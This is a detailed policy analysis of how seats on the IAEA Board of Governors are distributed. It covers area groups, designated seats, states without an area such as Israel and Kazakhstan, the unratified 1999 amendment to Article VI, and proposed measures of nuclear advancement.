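Most of the other replies were about the Board's size. Britain doubted that a larger Board would work efficiently, or that many states would want the burden of a seat. In 1978 the sponsors cut their request to one extra seat for each area, but Canada still said that nobody had made the case for enlargement. By 1981 the United States was pointing out that the Board was already among the largest bodies of its kind in the UN system. The Board's chairman reported in 1977 that some members feared every other area would press its own claim, as Mexico had threatened to do in 1956.

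These are reasons not to add seats, but they do not apply to redistributing the existing ones, which Nigeria suggested in 1982. Redistribution would not have made the Board less efficient, although some other area would have had to lose seats.

Opponents of enlargement were making much the same case in 1995, when the IAEA recorded their reasons. They said that the Board was already large enough for the Agency's membership, that some other UN organisations had proportionally smaller governing bodies, and that the Board's rules of procedure let every member state take part in its work. Taking part under those rules is roughly what Ghana and Tunisia were allowed in 1962, when they could attend but not vote.

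### What the figures show

In 1983 Egypt gave the Board the membership figures for 1957, 1963 and 1973 to show that the proportion of states with a seat was shrinking. The Agency had 182 members in September 2026, after Timor-Leste joined, according to allAfrica. The last column of the table leaves out designated seats and the states that held them, so it shows the other states' chances of having a seat.

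| Year | Members | Board seats | Board seats as a share of members | Elected seats as a share of members without a designated seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% | 21% |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 19% |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% | 24% |
| 2026 | 182 | 35 | 19% | 13% |

Egypt's own figures show less of a decline than Egypt claimed. The share fell between 1957 and 1963 and then held steady for ten years. The odds for a state without a designated seat improved in 1973, because the number of elected seats rose from 12 to 22. Since then, however, the Agency has gained 79 members and the Board only one seat, which went to China, so an ordinary member's chance of being on the Board in a given year has nearly halved.

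Restoring the 1957 ratio of Board seats to member states would take a Board of 70. In 1995 the African Group asked for a Board equal to a third of the membership, which meant about 41 seats then and would mean 61 today, more than the Agency's entire membership in 1957. The longer members wait, the more seats it takes to meet this demand, and the stronger the efficiency argument against enlargement becomes.

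The shortage affects every area, however, so it does not by itself show that Africa or MESA is worse off than the rest. Comparing the areas requires knowing how many members each has, but the Agency has never adopted a list of which members belong to each area. The closest is a list that the Board's chairman proposed in 1997, which assigned all 125 members to areas by geographical proximity. IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997) reproduces it.

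The table compares that list with the distribution of seats, which was the same in 1997 as it is now. The Board now has 35 seats for 182 members, or one seat for every 5.2 members. The last column multiplies each area's seats by 5.2 to give the number of members for which those seats would be exactly proportional today.

| Area | Seats | Share of seats | Members in 1997 | Share of members in 1997 | Members that would match its seats in 2026 |
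|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 6% | 2 | 2% | 10 |
| Latin America | 6 | 17% | 20 | 16% | 31 |
| Western Europe | 8 | 23% | 23 | 18% | 42 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 11% | 20 | 16% | 21 |
| Africa | 5⅓ | 15% | 27 | 22% | 28 |
| MESA | 3⅔ | 10% | 18 | 14% | 19 |
| SEAP | 2⅔ | 8% | 8 | 6% | 14 |
| Far East | 3⅓ | 10% | 7 | 6% | 17 |
| **Total** | **35** | **100%** | **125** | **100%** | **182** |

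In 1997 Africa, MESA and Eastern Europe each had a little over 70 per cent of the seats that their membership would have justified, but Eastern Europe's claim has attracted far less attention.

Africa's position is clearly worse today. The United Nations has 193 members, 54 of them African, and the Agency has 182, so only about a dozen of the world's states can be missing from the Agency. Even if all of them were African, Africa would still have around forty members, or 22 per cent of the total. Forty members would justify between seven and eight seats, and Africa has 5⅓. If the 39 members other than South Africa took equal turns at the area's elected seats, each would wait 16 years between terms, compared with about nine in 1977.

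Western Europe is at the other extreme. The 1997 list left out only three small states there (Andorra, Malta and San Marino), so the area can hardly have more than 26 members, yet it has enough seats for 42. The number of advanced states in the area explains only part of this. Excluding the designated seats and the states that hold them, Western Europe has one elected seat for about every five states, compared with one for every nine at best in Africa.

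MESA's claim has become weaker, at least on paper. The chairman's list gave it 18 members, but only 15 without Israel, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which the group had not admitted. Bahrain and Nepal have joined since then, and of the other states in the region that the list omitted, only Bhutan, the Maldives and Oman could also have joined. The group therefore has between 17 and 20 members, and its seats would suit a group of 19. This balance depends partly on keeping neighbours out, because the group would be short of seats again if it admitted Israel, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan.

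### The same states every year

Since 2015, Iran has used a recurring General Conference agenda item on the Agency's efficiency and effectiveness to attack what it calls the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states in the Board's designated seats. Iran argues that this makes the more representative General Conference subordinate to a body on which most members could never sit.

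The last part is an exaggeration, since any state in an area group can be elected, and Iran itself was on the Board in 1963. Most members, though, can never expect to hold a seat continuously.

Other states had objected before Iran. In 1969 Pakistan argued that if the Board had to have permanent seats, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. The following year Lebanon and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) proposed replacing designation with annual elections, in which the outgoing Board would fill ten seats, with a fixed number for each area. No other delegation commented when the Board considered the proposal. In 1988 the Philippines said that an agency open to all states could not justify two classes of Board member.

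Iran also has a particular interest in the question because the Board judges its compliance with safeguards. In June 2024, for example, the Board demanded that Iran explain traces of uranium at two undeclared sites, according to Kommersant's report on the 2026 election. This interest may explain why Iran has pressed the point so hard, but it does not affect whether the point is right.

The British and American replies did not answer the complaint very well. Britain insisted that the Board was "the Agency's highest policy-making body", but if so, its membership matters more. The United States said the appropriate process for changing the Board's composition was the 1999 resolution, which approved an enlargement. But that enlargement would add more of the quasi-permanent members that some governments object to, raising the number of designated seats from 13 to 18 and their share of the Board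 from 37 to 42 per cent.

A better defence would be that the designated members are not quite "self-perpetuating", because they need the votes of elected members every year. They are still "quasi-permanent", because South Africa's removal in 1977 is the only clear case of elected members using those votes against a long-standing designated member.

At the General Conference on 17 September 2026, Iran's delegation objected to the designation of the United States rather than to the category itself. It had already raised this objection in the Board. The delegation said that US membership would create "a structural conflict of interest" and damage the Board's neutrality, according to TASS's *Iran’s UN mission objects to US designation for IAEA Board membership*.

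Iran also called the designation of the United States incompatible with the Statute. That claim is hard to maintain, because the United States clearly meets the test of technological advancement. A Board majority could still decline to designate it on political grounds, but the General Conference has no vote on designations, so Iran could only put its objection on record there.

### Israel and the Middle East and South Asia group

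The third complaint concerns a gap in Article VI, which names eight areas but does not say which states belong to them. Each area's group, not the IAEA's staff, decides which states to admit, and it has no duty to accept an applicant or even to follow geography. A member that no group has admitted is called an "arealess" state and cannot win an elected seat. In theory the Board could still designate it as one of the ten most advanced states in the world, because that test does not depend on area, but arealess states such as Fiji and Laos are not advanced enough to qualify.

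A state without an area also lacks the backing that a group gives its members for other posts. Kuwait became the Board's chair in September 2026 as MESA's representative and thanked the group for supporting its candidacy, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الكويت تؤكد التزامها دعم الاستخدام السلمي للطاقة النووية*.

Israel is the most disputed case. Its location would place it in MESA, but the Arab states there refuse to admit it. In 1995 Israel submitted a draft resolution on group membership, which the General Conference did not adopt. In 1996 members again failed to agree on a resolution, and the Conference's president instead read out a statement that came out of informal talks. The statement reaffirmed the sovereign equality of all members, a principle in Article IV of the Statute, and concluded that every member must therefore belong to one of the eight areas.

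The statement did not mention Israel, but Iran and Pakistan objected that it was essentially Israel's draft from the previous year. Morocco defended the statement. Iran and Pakistan may well have been right about its origin, but that is not a reason to reject the principle, which protects Kazakhstan and Fiji as much as Israel.

The Board's chairman, Peter Walker, explained the reasoning in more detail in 1997. He argued that Article VI assumes every member is in an area, and that members are not equal if a state without an area cannot serve on the Board. He added that listing a state in an area was "purely for electoral purposes", and he proposed putting Israel in MESA.

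Walker suggested making this acceptable by delaying its effect. Israel would tell the Board that it intended to work within MESA when it eventually sought a seat, and that it expected the same treatment as the group's other members. The Board would take this statement as Israel's commitment not to seek a seat for four years after the new rules took effect.

The Arab states did not accept this. In July 1998 Kuwait wrote to the Board's chairman on their behalf, saying that they could agree to any solution that did not place Israel in MESA before "a just, comprehensive and permanent peace in the Middle East". They also wanted each area to have the right to decide who joined it. Kuwait added that none of this should delay the Board's enlargement.

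Besides filling a quota, the members of an area group decide whose turn it is, put forward candidates and consult one another. Arab governments in a group with Israel would therefore have to deal with it regularly and sometimes give way to it. In September 1998 the Board tried to separate these functions by recommending that the Conference, when it adopted the enlargement, record that any political consultation among interested states over the list of areas would respect those states' wishes.

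This partly met the practical objection, but it could not satisfy a demand that peace come first. The Statute provides no basis for such a condition. Under it, the General Conference can suspend persistent violators, but one area cannot keep a member in good standing off the Board indefinitely.

### Kazakhstan and the other states without an area

Most states without an area have no dispute like Israel's. In 2021 Kazakhstan told the General Conference that it had spent thirty years trying to join a group, although it had met all its obligations as a member. Kazakhstan has put the question of sovereign equality on the agenda every year since 2022, and in August 2023 it circulated a list of 17 states without an area.

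On 29 September 2023 the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to adopt a resolution on restoring sovereign equality. The resolution encouraged the groups "to exercise appropriate flexibility" and endorsed a Group of Friends of Arealess States, which would work towards a complete list. It did not require any group to admit a state, or even to reply to an application.

The groups have a reason to delay admitting states, because each new member makes the others wait longer for a seat. The SEAP group seems to have nine members, the eight on the 1997 list and Brunei. Australia has the designated seat, so the other eight share one elected seat and two thirds of another. If they took equal turns, each would wait about seven and a half years between terms. Admitting the six Pacific island states that have no area would raise the wait to nearly fifteen years. The area would then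 have 15 members for 2⅔ seats, close to the Agency's average, so the existing members would lose an advantage but would not be worse off than most.

Members proposed two ways around this, according to Mayhew. The Group of Friends, then chaired by Argentina, circulated the first in November 2024. A regional group that left an application unanswered would lose, once, its right to nominate a candidate for one of its elected seats. A state without an area could then take that seat without joining the group.

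The second, written under Slovenia's chairmanship, proposed an area for each of the 17 states: seven in SEAP, four in MESA, three in the Far East, two in Eastern Europe and one, Israel, in Western Europe. Placing Israel there would have spared the Arab states the choice they had refused in 1998. Neither idea has gained much support.

Kazakhstan found its own way to make delay disruptive. Just before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would stand for a Far East seat that the group had meant for the Philippines. The Conference would have had to choose between the two in an open contest, only two years after 99 states had voted for Kazakhstan's resolution. Some members feared that the dispute would dominate the meeting.

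Delegates negotiated a settlement, much of it on the floor of the plenary hall. The Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board met in November. Kazakhstan reportedly asked for the two countries to be put forward separately, possibly so that any member that wanted to keep it out would have to object to it by name. The Philippines took the seat and Kazakhstan entered the group. The settlement did not resolve whether the Conference could legally have elected Kazakhstan to an area's seat while the area's members refused to admit it.

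Kyrgyzstan does not seem to have got in. Kazakhstan Today's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts to Promote the Principle* (2026) names the five states that joined groups between 2023 and March 2026: Bahrain, Brunei, Cambodia, Kazakhstan and Nepal. That reduced the number of arealess states from 17 to 12, which was still the figure in early September. Taking the five away from the 17 in Slovenia's paper leaves:

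- Fiji, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Tonga and Vanuatu in the Pacific;
- Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan in Central Asia;
- Laos;
- Israel.

An average group of 12 Agency members would hold two of the Board's 35 seats at any time, but these 12 hold none. Kazakhstan has joined the Far East group, where it must wait its turn for a seat. Korea, Mongolia, the Philippines and Vietnam used to share the group's one elected seat and its one-third share of another, so each spent about four years off the Board between terms. Now that Cambodia and Kazakhstan are also in the group, the wait is about seven years.

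The number of states without an area may already be rising again. The Agency does not place new members in an area group before admitting them, so Timor-Leste, which joined in time for the 2026 Conference, becomes the thirteenth state without an area unless South East Asia and the Pacific or another group accepts it.

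## Enlarging the Board: three amendments that took effect and one that has not

Article VI fixes the number of elected seats for each area, so adding seats for an area requires amending the Statute. Any member state can propose an amendment, but the Director General must receive it at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it. The Board comments on the proposal but cannot block it. The Conference must approve it by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of all member states must then accept it under their own constitutional procedures and deposit a document saying so with the US government, which keeps the Statute. The IAEA explains that the amendment then comes into force for every member, including those that never accepted it.

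A state can abstain from the Conference's vote or miss it without affecting the result, but if it does nothing at the acceptance stage, that counts as a refusal.

The Conference has approved four changes to the Board's composition, whose history Mayhew traces through the Agency's archives.

| Approved | Size of the Board | What prompted it | Main alternative | Conference vote | Time until it took effect |
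|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 23 to 25 | Too few seats for Africa and the Middle East | Two more designated seats (Argentina) | By acclamation | 16 months |
| 1970 | 25 to 34 | New member states and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A Board of 31 (Soviet Union) | 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions | 2 years 8 months |
| 1984 | 34 to 35 | China joined the Agency | None | Passed without difficulty | About 5 years |
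| 1999 | 35 to 43 | Demands from Africa and MESA since 1977 | An increase of six seats | Nearly unanimous | Not in effect after 27 years |

### From 23 seats to 34

In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board for an amendment that would improve the representation of Africa and the Middle East. South Africa proposed two more elected seats, one guaranteed to that area and one that would probably go to it. Argentina feared that this would cost Latin America seats, and instead proposed two more designated seats, one for each area. Iraq and Mexico worked out a compromise that added two elected seats and guaranteed three seats each to Africa and the Middle East and to Latin America, which the General Conference's request had not covered. The Soviet Union wanted a Board divided equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but never formally proposed it. Canada said it would vote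 for the compromise "without enthusiasm", and only Argentina opposed it on the Board.

The 1970 amendment was harder to negotiate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, gave the Agency much more inspecting to do, and in the same year a conference of states without nuclear weapons called for a more broadly representative Board. By February 1970 a committee had eight competing proposals. Neither the committee nor the Board could agree on a single text, so in July the Board sent five proposals to the General Conference without recommending any.

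The winning text grew out of an Italian draft. It raised the number of seats reserved for the world's most advanced states from five to nine, abolished the seats for producers and suppliers of assistance, and increased the elected seats from 12 to 22. The Soviet Union proposed a Board of 31, arguing that developing countries would carry proportionately more weight on a smaller Board. But its text gave areas outside Europe at most 13 of the 31 seats, or 42 per cent, while the winning text gave them 15 elected seats out of 34, or 44 per cent.

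The Soviet Union's allies had a stronger case when they objected to who would get the new designated seats. Czechoslovakia said that the text gave "undue weight to Western Europe in the permanent seats", and Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia tried to cut the number of designated seats from nine to seven. The designated members in 1973 did include two Western European states that had not been designated in 1963, West Germany and Italy, and Italy had drafted the formula that gave it a seat. Czechoslovakia had an interest too, since it had held one of the producers' seats that the amendment abolished.

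### A seat for China

The People's Republic of China joined the Agency in 1984. That June the Board agreed, "unanimously and even without any discussion", to recommend an amendment to make room for it. The amendment raised the number of seats for the world's most advanced states from nine to ten.

Mayhew says this took effect in 1990, but a leaflet from the IAEA's legal office gives 1989. The legal office is probably right, because it handles amendments and their acceptance. The date made no practical difference to China, which has had a designated seat since 1984.

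China could take its seat five years early probably because the old text already had room for it. Under that text, if the nine most advanced states lay in *k* areas, the number of designated seats was

9 + (8 − *k*) = 17 − *k*.

In 1973 there were 12 designated members, so the nine most advanced members lay in five areas (*k* = 5). Two of the nine were in North America and four in Western Europe, and the Soviet Union and Japan were surely among them. The ninth was the leading state of one of the other areas, perhaps India. If the Board replaced India with China among the nine, India would keep its seat as the most advanced state in the Middle East and South Asia. The nine would then lie in only four areas, and the number of designated seats would rise to 13.

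With ten states in five areas, the amendment again produced 13 designated seats. It also made China's seat more certain, because that seat no longer depended on the Board leaving India or a similar state out of the top group.

This helps to explain why nobody argued, not even the governments that thought a Board of 34 was already large enough. No other state lost its seat when China joined the Board, and everyone knew who would fill the new one. An extra elected seat, by contrast, has to go to one area, which gives every other area a reason to ask for one too.

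African and Middle Eastern states might have refused to support China's seat until they had more of their own, but they would have had little leverage if the Board could seat China without an amendment. Pakistan did point to the contrast, and recalled its warning that refusing a modest increase would lead to demands for a much bigger one. It said that this moment "had now arrived". Canada instead questioned whether it was proper to reopen the elected seats so soon after adding a designated one.

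### Why the elected seats stayed deadlocked

By then the proposal to give Africa three more elected seats and MESA two had been under discussion for seven years. Its sponsors never put it to a vote, although Senegal reminded the Conference in 1978 that the 1970 amendment had passed by a vote and not by unanimity.

Even if the sponsors had won a vote, 73 of the Agency's 109 members in 1977 would have had to accept the amendment. Africa and MESA had 41 members and Latin America had about 20. Even with all of these, the sponsors would have been about a dozen short. They would have needed support from other areas, but the industrialised states mostly saw no problem to solve.

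In June 1980 the Board's chairman reported four positions among members. Some wanted one extra seat for each of the two areas, a larger number wanted the full five extra seats, others wanted to reconsider the whole of Article VI, and the rest were undecided. Two years later the chairman reported that no formula could win general support, and that opinions differed within area groups as well as between them.

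Spain took up the idea of rewriting the whole article. It proposed giving designated seats to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity and letting the Board grow with the Agency's membership. Zambia complained in 1983 that a simple imbalance had turned into "the thorny problem of amending Article VI as a whole". By 1985 Spain had settled on a Board of 44, with 20 designated and 24 elected seats. In 1986 Italy, Belgium, Spain and Sweden, later joined by Portugal, proposed the same total with 17 designated and 27 elected seats.

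Both plans would have given Africa eight seats and MESA five. They would also have raised Western Europe from eight seats to eleven, the largest increase for any area, although Western Europe already had more than its share. All five sponsors of the second plan were Western European.

Belgium said openly that one purpose of the Spanish plan was to keep the "blocking third", by which it apparently meant a third of the votes in Western hands. However regrettable that might seem, Belgium said, no revision had any chance of success without it. On a Board of 35, Western Europe has eight seats, North America two, and Japan and Australia one each. Those 12 votes are exactly enough to defeat a budget. On a Board of 44, defeating a budget takes 15 votes, and the same group would have had exactly 15 under either plan.

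### The argument over size

In 1987 the United States circulated a paper opposing a Board of 44. It argued that consensus would be harder to reach, that the chair would be under more pressure to consult everyone, and that members would rely more on bargaining among the Board's three broad political groupings. The United States also expected higher costs and more scheduling problems, and was concerned that an "executive body" might turn into a "legislative" one and take over some of the General Conference's role.

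Italy, Belgium, Portugal, Spain and Sweden replied that a larger Board would satisfy Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and Western Europe, and would give seats to more medium-sized states without nuclear weapons. They said it would also recognise nuclear-capable states in Eastern Europe and Latin America, improve transparency, preserve the existing balance and make the chair's job easier.

The reply mostly lists the states that would be pleased and barely addresses efficiency. Its claim about the chair is plausible only if most of the pressure comes from states seeking a seat on the Board. The American claim is simpler, because even if the chair speaks to each member only once, 44 members require about a quarter more conversations than 35.

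But the American paper's concerns, as Mayhew reports them, were predictions. The obvious place to look for evidence that larger boards work badly would have been the Board's earlier expansion, by more than a third, in 1973. States without a seat can also attend and speak, so enlarging the Board mainly changes who may vote.

The worry about a second legislature was reasonable when 44 seats would have covered about two-fifths of the membership. It is much weaker today, because a Board of 43 would include fewer than a quarter of the Agency's 182 members, a smaller share than the 25-member Board did in 1963.

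In 1988 another working group found an easier way to include more states. The Board opened its committees on technical assistance and on the budget to all IAEA members, which required no amendment. This was the group's only concrete result, and it gave states outside the Board more access to the Board's work but no additional votes.

### From the 1997 package to the 1999 text

By 1997 member states were holding three separate negotiations in Vienna about the Board: its size, how to judge technological advancement, and which state belonged to which area. Walker, the Board's chairman, tried to settle all three with a package of six more seats, a list of indicators to guide designation, and a list assigning every member to an area. No part of the package would take effect until the amendment enlarging the Board did.

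Walker wanted to abolish the category of globally advanced members and give each area a fixed number of designated seats. According to the seat numbers the IAEA published, Latin America, Eastern Europe, MESA and the Far East would each gain one designated seat, for a total of 17. Elected seats would rise from 22 to 24, mainly for Africa, bringing the Board to 41 members. Elected members could serve consecutive terms. Only a member state can propose an amendment, so Canada submitted this one, intending to withdraw it if the package failed.

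The African Group disliked the part of the proposal that left Africa with one designated seat while three other areas went from one to two. Sudan submitted a text on the group's behalf that gave Africa a second designated seat, for a total of 18 designated members and a Board of 42. Morocco separately proposed a Board of 45. That autumn the Conference welcomed all three proposals without endorsing any. Walker's list also placed Israel in MESA, which the Arab states would not accept.

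In June 1998 Japan submitted the proposal that became the basis of the final amendment. Its text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Report of the Board of Governors on Article VI of the Statute* (1998), gave every area the same number of seats as Canada's amendment. But Canada's amendment included a completed list of areas, so anyone who rejected the list had to reject the whole amendment. Japan's left the list out so that states could begin accepting the new seat numbers at once, while the Board and the Conference would adopt a list later, each by a two-thirds majority.

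Kuwait replied for the Arab states on 15 July, in a letter circulated by the IAEA. It called the draft a good basis for negotiation but set three conditions:

- seven new seats instead of six;
- a right for each area to decide who could join it, alongside a right for each state to join "a certain area";
- separate adoption of each area's list.

The two rights in the second condition conflict when an area refuses a state that wants to join. The third condition would have let seven areas complete their lists while MESA's remained open.

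By September the disagreement over the Board's size had narrowed to one seat, but many delegations considered that seat crucial. The Board could not agree, and the Conference sent the matter back for another year.

Miroslav Gregoric of Slovenia, the next chairman, kept the seat numbers and worked on the rules for adopting the list. In May 1999 he suggested raising the required majority from two-thirds to 90 per cent in both bodies. He also proposed dropping a provision in Japan's text that no state could be moved to another area without its consent. The formal version, which he submitted on Slovenia's behalf on 25 June, instead required consensus within any area affected, so the veto over a move passed from the state itself to the members of those areas.

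This won over the Arab states, subject to agreement on size. The European Union had originally wanted no enlargement and would accept more than six additional seats only under very specific conditions. The African Group wanted at least seven, and many Board members supported eight.

On 24 September the Board considered three drafts for a Board of 43, which differed mainly in how Latin America and Eastern Europe would share the floating seats. Including those shares, Pakistan's draft gave Latin America 6⅔ seats and Eastern Europe 6, Slovakia's gave each of them 6⅓, and Morocco's was halfway between, with 6½ for Latin America and 6⅙ for Eastern Europe. A sixth of a seat is one two-year term every twelve years. According to the IAEA's record, South Africa's delegate said that it would be a pity to get stuck on this. Australia's delegate noted that no group was offering to give up a sixth of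 a seat.

The Latin American group still refused, and the Board sent the Conference four drafts without choosing among them. A week later, on 1 October 1999, the Conference approved an amendment with the seat numbers Morocco had proposed. The Conference's president said the long-standing problem of Article VI had been resolved.

### What the amendment would change

The table compares the present seats with those in the final text of the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999), and divides each floating seat equally among the areas that share it.

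| Area | Designated: now | Designated: proposed | Elected: now | Elected: proposed | Total: now | Total: proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4½ | 6 | 6½ | +½ |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4⅔ | 8 | 8⅔ | +⅔ |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4⅙ | 4 | 6⅙ | +2⅙ |
| Africa | 1 | 2 | 4⅓ | 5 | 5⅓ | 7 | +1⅔ |
| MESA | 1 | 2 | 2⅔ | 3⅔ | 3⅔ | 5⅔ | +2 |
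| SEAP | 1 | 1 | 1⅔ | 2 | 2⅔ | 3 | +⅓ |
| Far East | 2 | 3 | 1⅓ | 1 | 3⅓ | 4 | +⅔ |
| **Total** | **13** | **18** | **22** | **25** | **35** | **43** | **+8** |

Eastern Europe, which had complained far less than Africa, would gain the most. Africa's share of the Board would rise from 15 to 16 per cent. If about forty of the IAEA's members are African, a proportional share would be between nine and ten of the 43 seats. Africa would still be about two and a half seats short, a slightly larger shortfall than it has now.

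Smaller states in Latin America would benefit more than the total indicates. Argentina and Brazil now hold one designated and one elected seat between them. They would presumably each take a designated seat, leaving 4½ elected seats for the region's other states instead of four.

The amendment would also fix the number of designated seats, so the Board's size would no longer depend on how many areas the most advanced states come from. The text still refers to "the eighteen members most advanced" in nuclear technology, but it divides the 18 seats by area, so in practice the Board would choose the most advanced states within each area. A fifth Western European state could not be designated even if it ranked among the ten most advanced in the world.

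The new text also omits the rule against consecutive elected terms, a less conspicuous change that African and Asian states had asked for in 1977. Small states could then wait longer for a seat, because a powerful member of their area could try to keep its elected seat. Its success would depend on how firmly its group insisted on taking turns.

The blocking third makes the European Union's reluctance easier to understand. Defeating a budget on a Board of 43 would take 15 votes. North America, Western Europe, Japan and Australia would have 12 or 13, depending on the floating seats, so they would need outside support to defeat a budget, which they can now do alone. Even so, France, Germany and the United Kingdom had all accepted the amendment by the end of 2001.

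### Two-thirds of a growing membership

The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2001) sets out two conditions for the amendment to take effect, neither of which has been met. Two-thirds of all members must accept it, and both the Board and the Conference must approve a list of areas by 90 per cent of those voting.

Acceptances came fairly quickly at first. Malta's came first, in December 1999, and there were 21 by July 2001 and 41 by the end of 2004. Only 29 more have followed in the nearly 22 years since. The latest came from Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*.

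| Date | Acceptances needed | Acceptances received | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 96 | 47 | 49 |
| July 2019 | 114 | 62 | 52 |
| July 2025 | 120 | 68 | 52 |
| September 2026 | 122 | 70 | 52 |

The middle two rows come from the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2019) and its successor, *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The last row is calculated from the Agency's 182 members and the 70 acceptances in the Dutch database.

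Since 2007 another 23 states have accepted the amendment, but the number required has risen by 26, so it is further from taking effect than it was then. Two-thirds of the Agency's members, rounded up, must accept it, so every three states that join raise the requirement by two. If all three accept the amendment at once, the shortfall shrinks by only one.

The number of acceptances required would level off at about 130 if all of the dozen or so states still outside the Agency joined. States have also been accepting faster, with seven doing so since July 2023, compared with three (San Marino, Kazakhstan and Belgium) in the six years before that. Even at the recent pace of a little over two a year, another 52 acceptances would take more than twenty years.

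Earlier amendments needed fewer acceptances. The one approved in 1970 needed about 69 and received them in under three years. The 1999 amendment now has 70, which would have been enough in 1973.

The pattern of acceptances bears little relation to who stands to gain.

| Area | Change in seats | Members that have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0 | 1 |
| Latin America | +½ | 9 |
| Western Europe | +⅔ | 25 |
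| Eastern Europe | +2⅙ | 16 |
| Africa | +1⅔ | 10 |
| MESA | +2 | 2 |
| SEAP | +⅓ | 1 |
| Far East | +⅔ | 3 |
| No area | none | 3 |
| **Total** | **+8** | **70** |

All 23 states on Walker's 1997 list for Western Europe have accepted the amendment, although the European Union had resisted the enlargement. In MESA, only Afghanistan and Pakistan have. Of the five states that asked for more seats in 1977, Libya and Pakistan have accepted, but Bangladesh, Egypt and Nigeria have not. Kuwait (which negotiated for the Arab states), Sudan (which submitted the African Group's text) and Iran have not accepted either.

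Five of the 13 states that appear to hold designated seats in 2026–27 have not accepted the pending amendment: the United States, Russia, China, India and Australia. This has no special legal weight, since each counts as one of 182 members. But it is awkward for the United States, which answered Iran's criticism of the Board by pointing to the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board.

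The states that would benefit could nearly meet the first condition themselves. About 30 African members and at least 15 in MESA have yet to accept the amendment, close to the 52 acceptances still missing. Some governments now consider the amendment out of date, and Iran wants a more thorough overhaul. Inertia probably matters too. On the same day in 1999, the Conference approved an amendment that would let the Agency budget for two years at a time, and it has not taken effect either, though it has nothing to do with seats or Israel.

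### The list of areas

Governments also have little reason to hurry while the second condition looks out of reach. If all 35 Board members vote, 32 must approve the list, so four can block it. Gregoric pointed this out in a note to his proposal, which the IAEA reproduced, and estimated that about ten votes could block the list in the Conference. It would take 19 if all 182 members voted today, or 11 at the turnout of the 2023 vote on sovereign equality, when 101 states voted for or against.

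The 1997 list already included 15 Arab states, enough to block a list in the Conference. On the 2026–27 Board they have three members, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and would need one ally to block a list there. The same rule would let the United States and three other Board members block any list that left Israel out.

The two conditions can be met in either order, so the Board can adopt a list before the acceptances arrive. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some told him that even having one would be politically untouchable, while others said there were several.

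States that join later would still face the problem after the list was completed. The amendment allows changes to the list only with a 90 per cent vote in both bodies and consensus within any area affected. If adding a new member counts as a change, as the wording suggests, a single state could keep a newcomer out of its area, and a majority of the Conference could not overrule it.

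## Measuring who is most advanced in nuclear technology

The 1999 amendment would change how many designated seats each area has, but not the test for filling them. The Board would still have to decide which states are the most advanced in nuclear technology, with no method set out in the Statute. In 1956 Egypt asked states that claimed superiority to prove it. Since 1969 several governments and working groups have tried to define what would count as proof, and most of the governments chose measures on which they did well.

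### Single measures

In 1956 Belgium, whose uranium came from the Congo, claimed seats for producers of uranium. The Congo became independent in 1960, and by 1969 Belgium preferred other measures. Mayhew reports that it wanted designation to take account of installed nuclear generating capacity and of the fuel cycle, the industrial steps from mining uranium to reprocessing or storing spent fuel. It proposed three categories of seats, based respectively on capacity, fuel-cycle activity and "manifold interests in or contribution to nuclear technology". The Agency could have measured the first two, but the third was so loose that almost any state with a research programme could have claimed to qualify.

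Spain's 1982 proposal would have left much less to judgment. Once the Board had settled the number of seats, it would have designated the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, using Agency-verified figures for the end of the previous year. Spain, which was building several reactors at the time, expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987.

But capacity measures how much nuclear electricity a country can generate, not how much its engineers know. By Spain's measure, the United Arab Emirates is about three times as advanced as Argentina, because it has about 5.3 gigawatts of capacity and Argentina has about 1.6. Yet the Emirates bought its four reactors from South Korea, while an Argentine company, INVAP, designed and built Australia's research reactor.

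The working group of 1988, which Brazil chaired, examined six models for dividing seats among the areas:

- the number of member states in each area;
- population;
- the level of nuclear power development;
- nuclear research capability;
- production of source material;
- assessed financial contributions to the Agency.

Only the third, fourth and fifth factors have much to do with advancement, and each of the six favours different areas. Counting member states helps Africa, while counting reactors helps North America and Western Europe. The group concluded that its analysis showed "the futility of adopting any single factor as the 'touchstone'" for the Board's composition. That was reasonable, but it left open whether a combination of factors might work. The General Conference asked the Board to set up the group again and keep examining proposals, according to the IAEA's *Revision of Article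 VI of the Statute as a Whole* (1988).

### A scheme with weights

A combination already existed by 1989. The scoring scheme that Belgium gave to the 1995 talks was the work of three people, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, who had extended the criteria of 1977. It is the only scheme among these attempts that says how much each factor should count. An assessor gives a state a mark of up to 7 on each of seven items, multiplies each mark by a weight and adds up the results:

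total = 7 × energy production and industry + 7 × fuel cycle + 5 × safety + 5 × research + 3 × international collaboration + 3 × other applications + 1 × uranium production.

The weights add up to 31, so the highest possible total is 217. Uranium can contribute at most 7 of those points, about 3 per cent, although the production of source materials is the only activity that Article VI names. A state could make up for having no uranium by scoring one mark higher on its reactor industry.

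The scheme is less exact than it looks. In the version reproduced in the IAEA's 1995 report, the energy item covers the nuclear share of a country's electricity, its ability to design, build and run plants, and its exports of reactors and components. The assessor has to combine these into a single mark, and the scheme doesn't say how. Two competent assessors could easily differ by one mark, which on this item changes the total by seven points.

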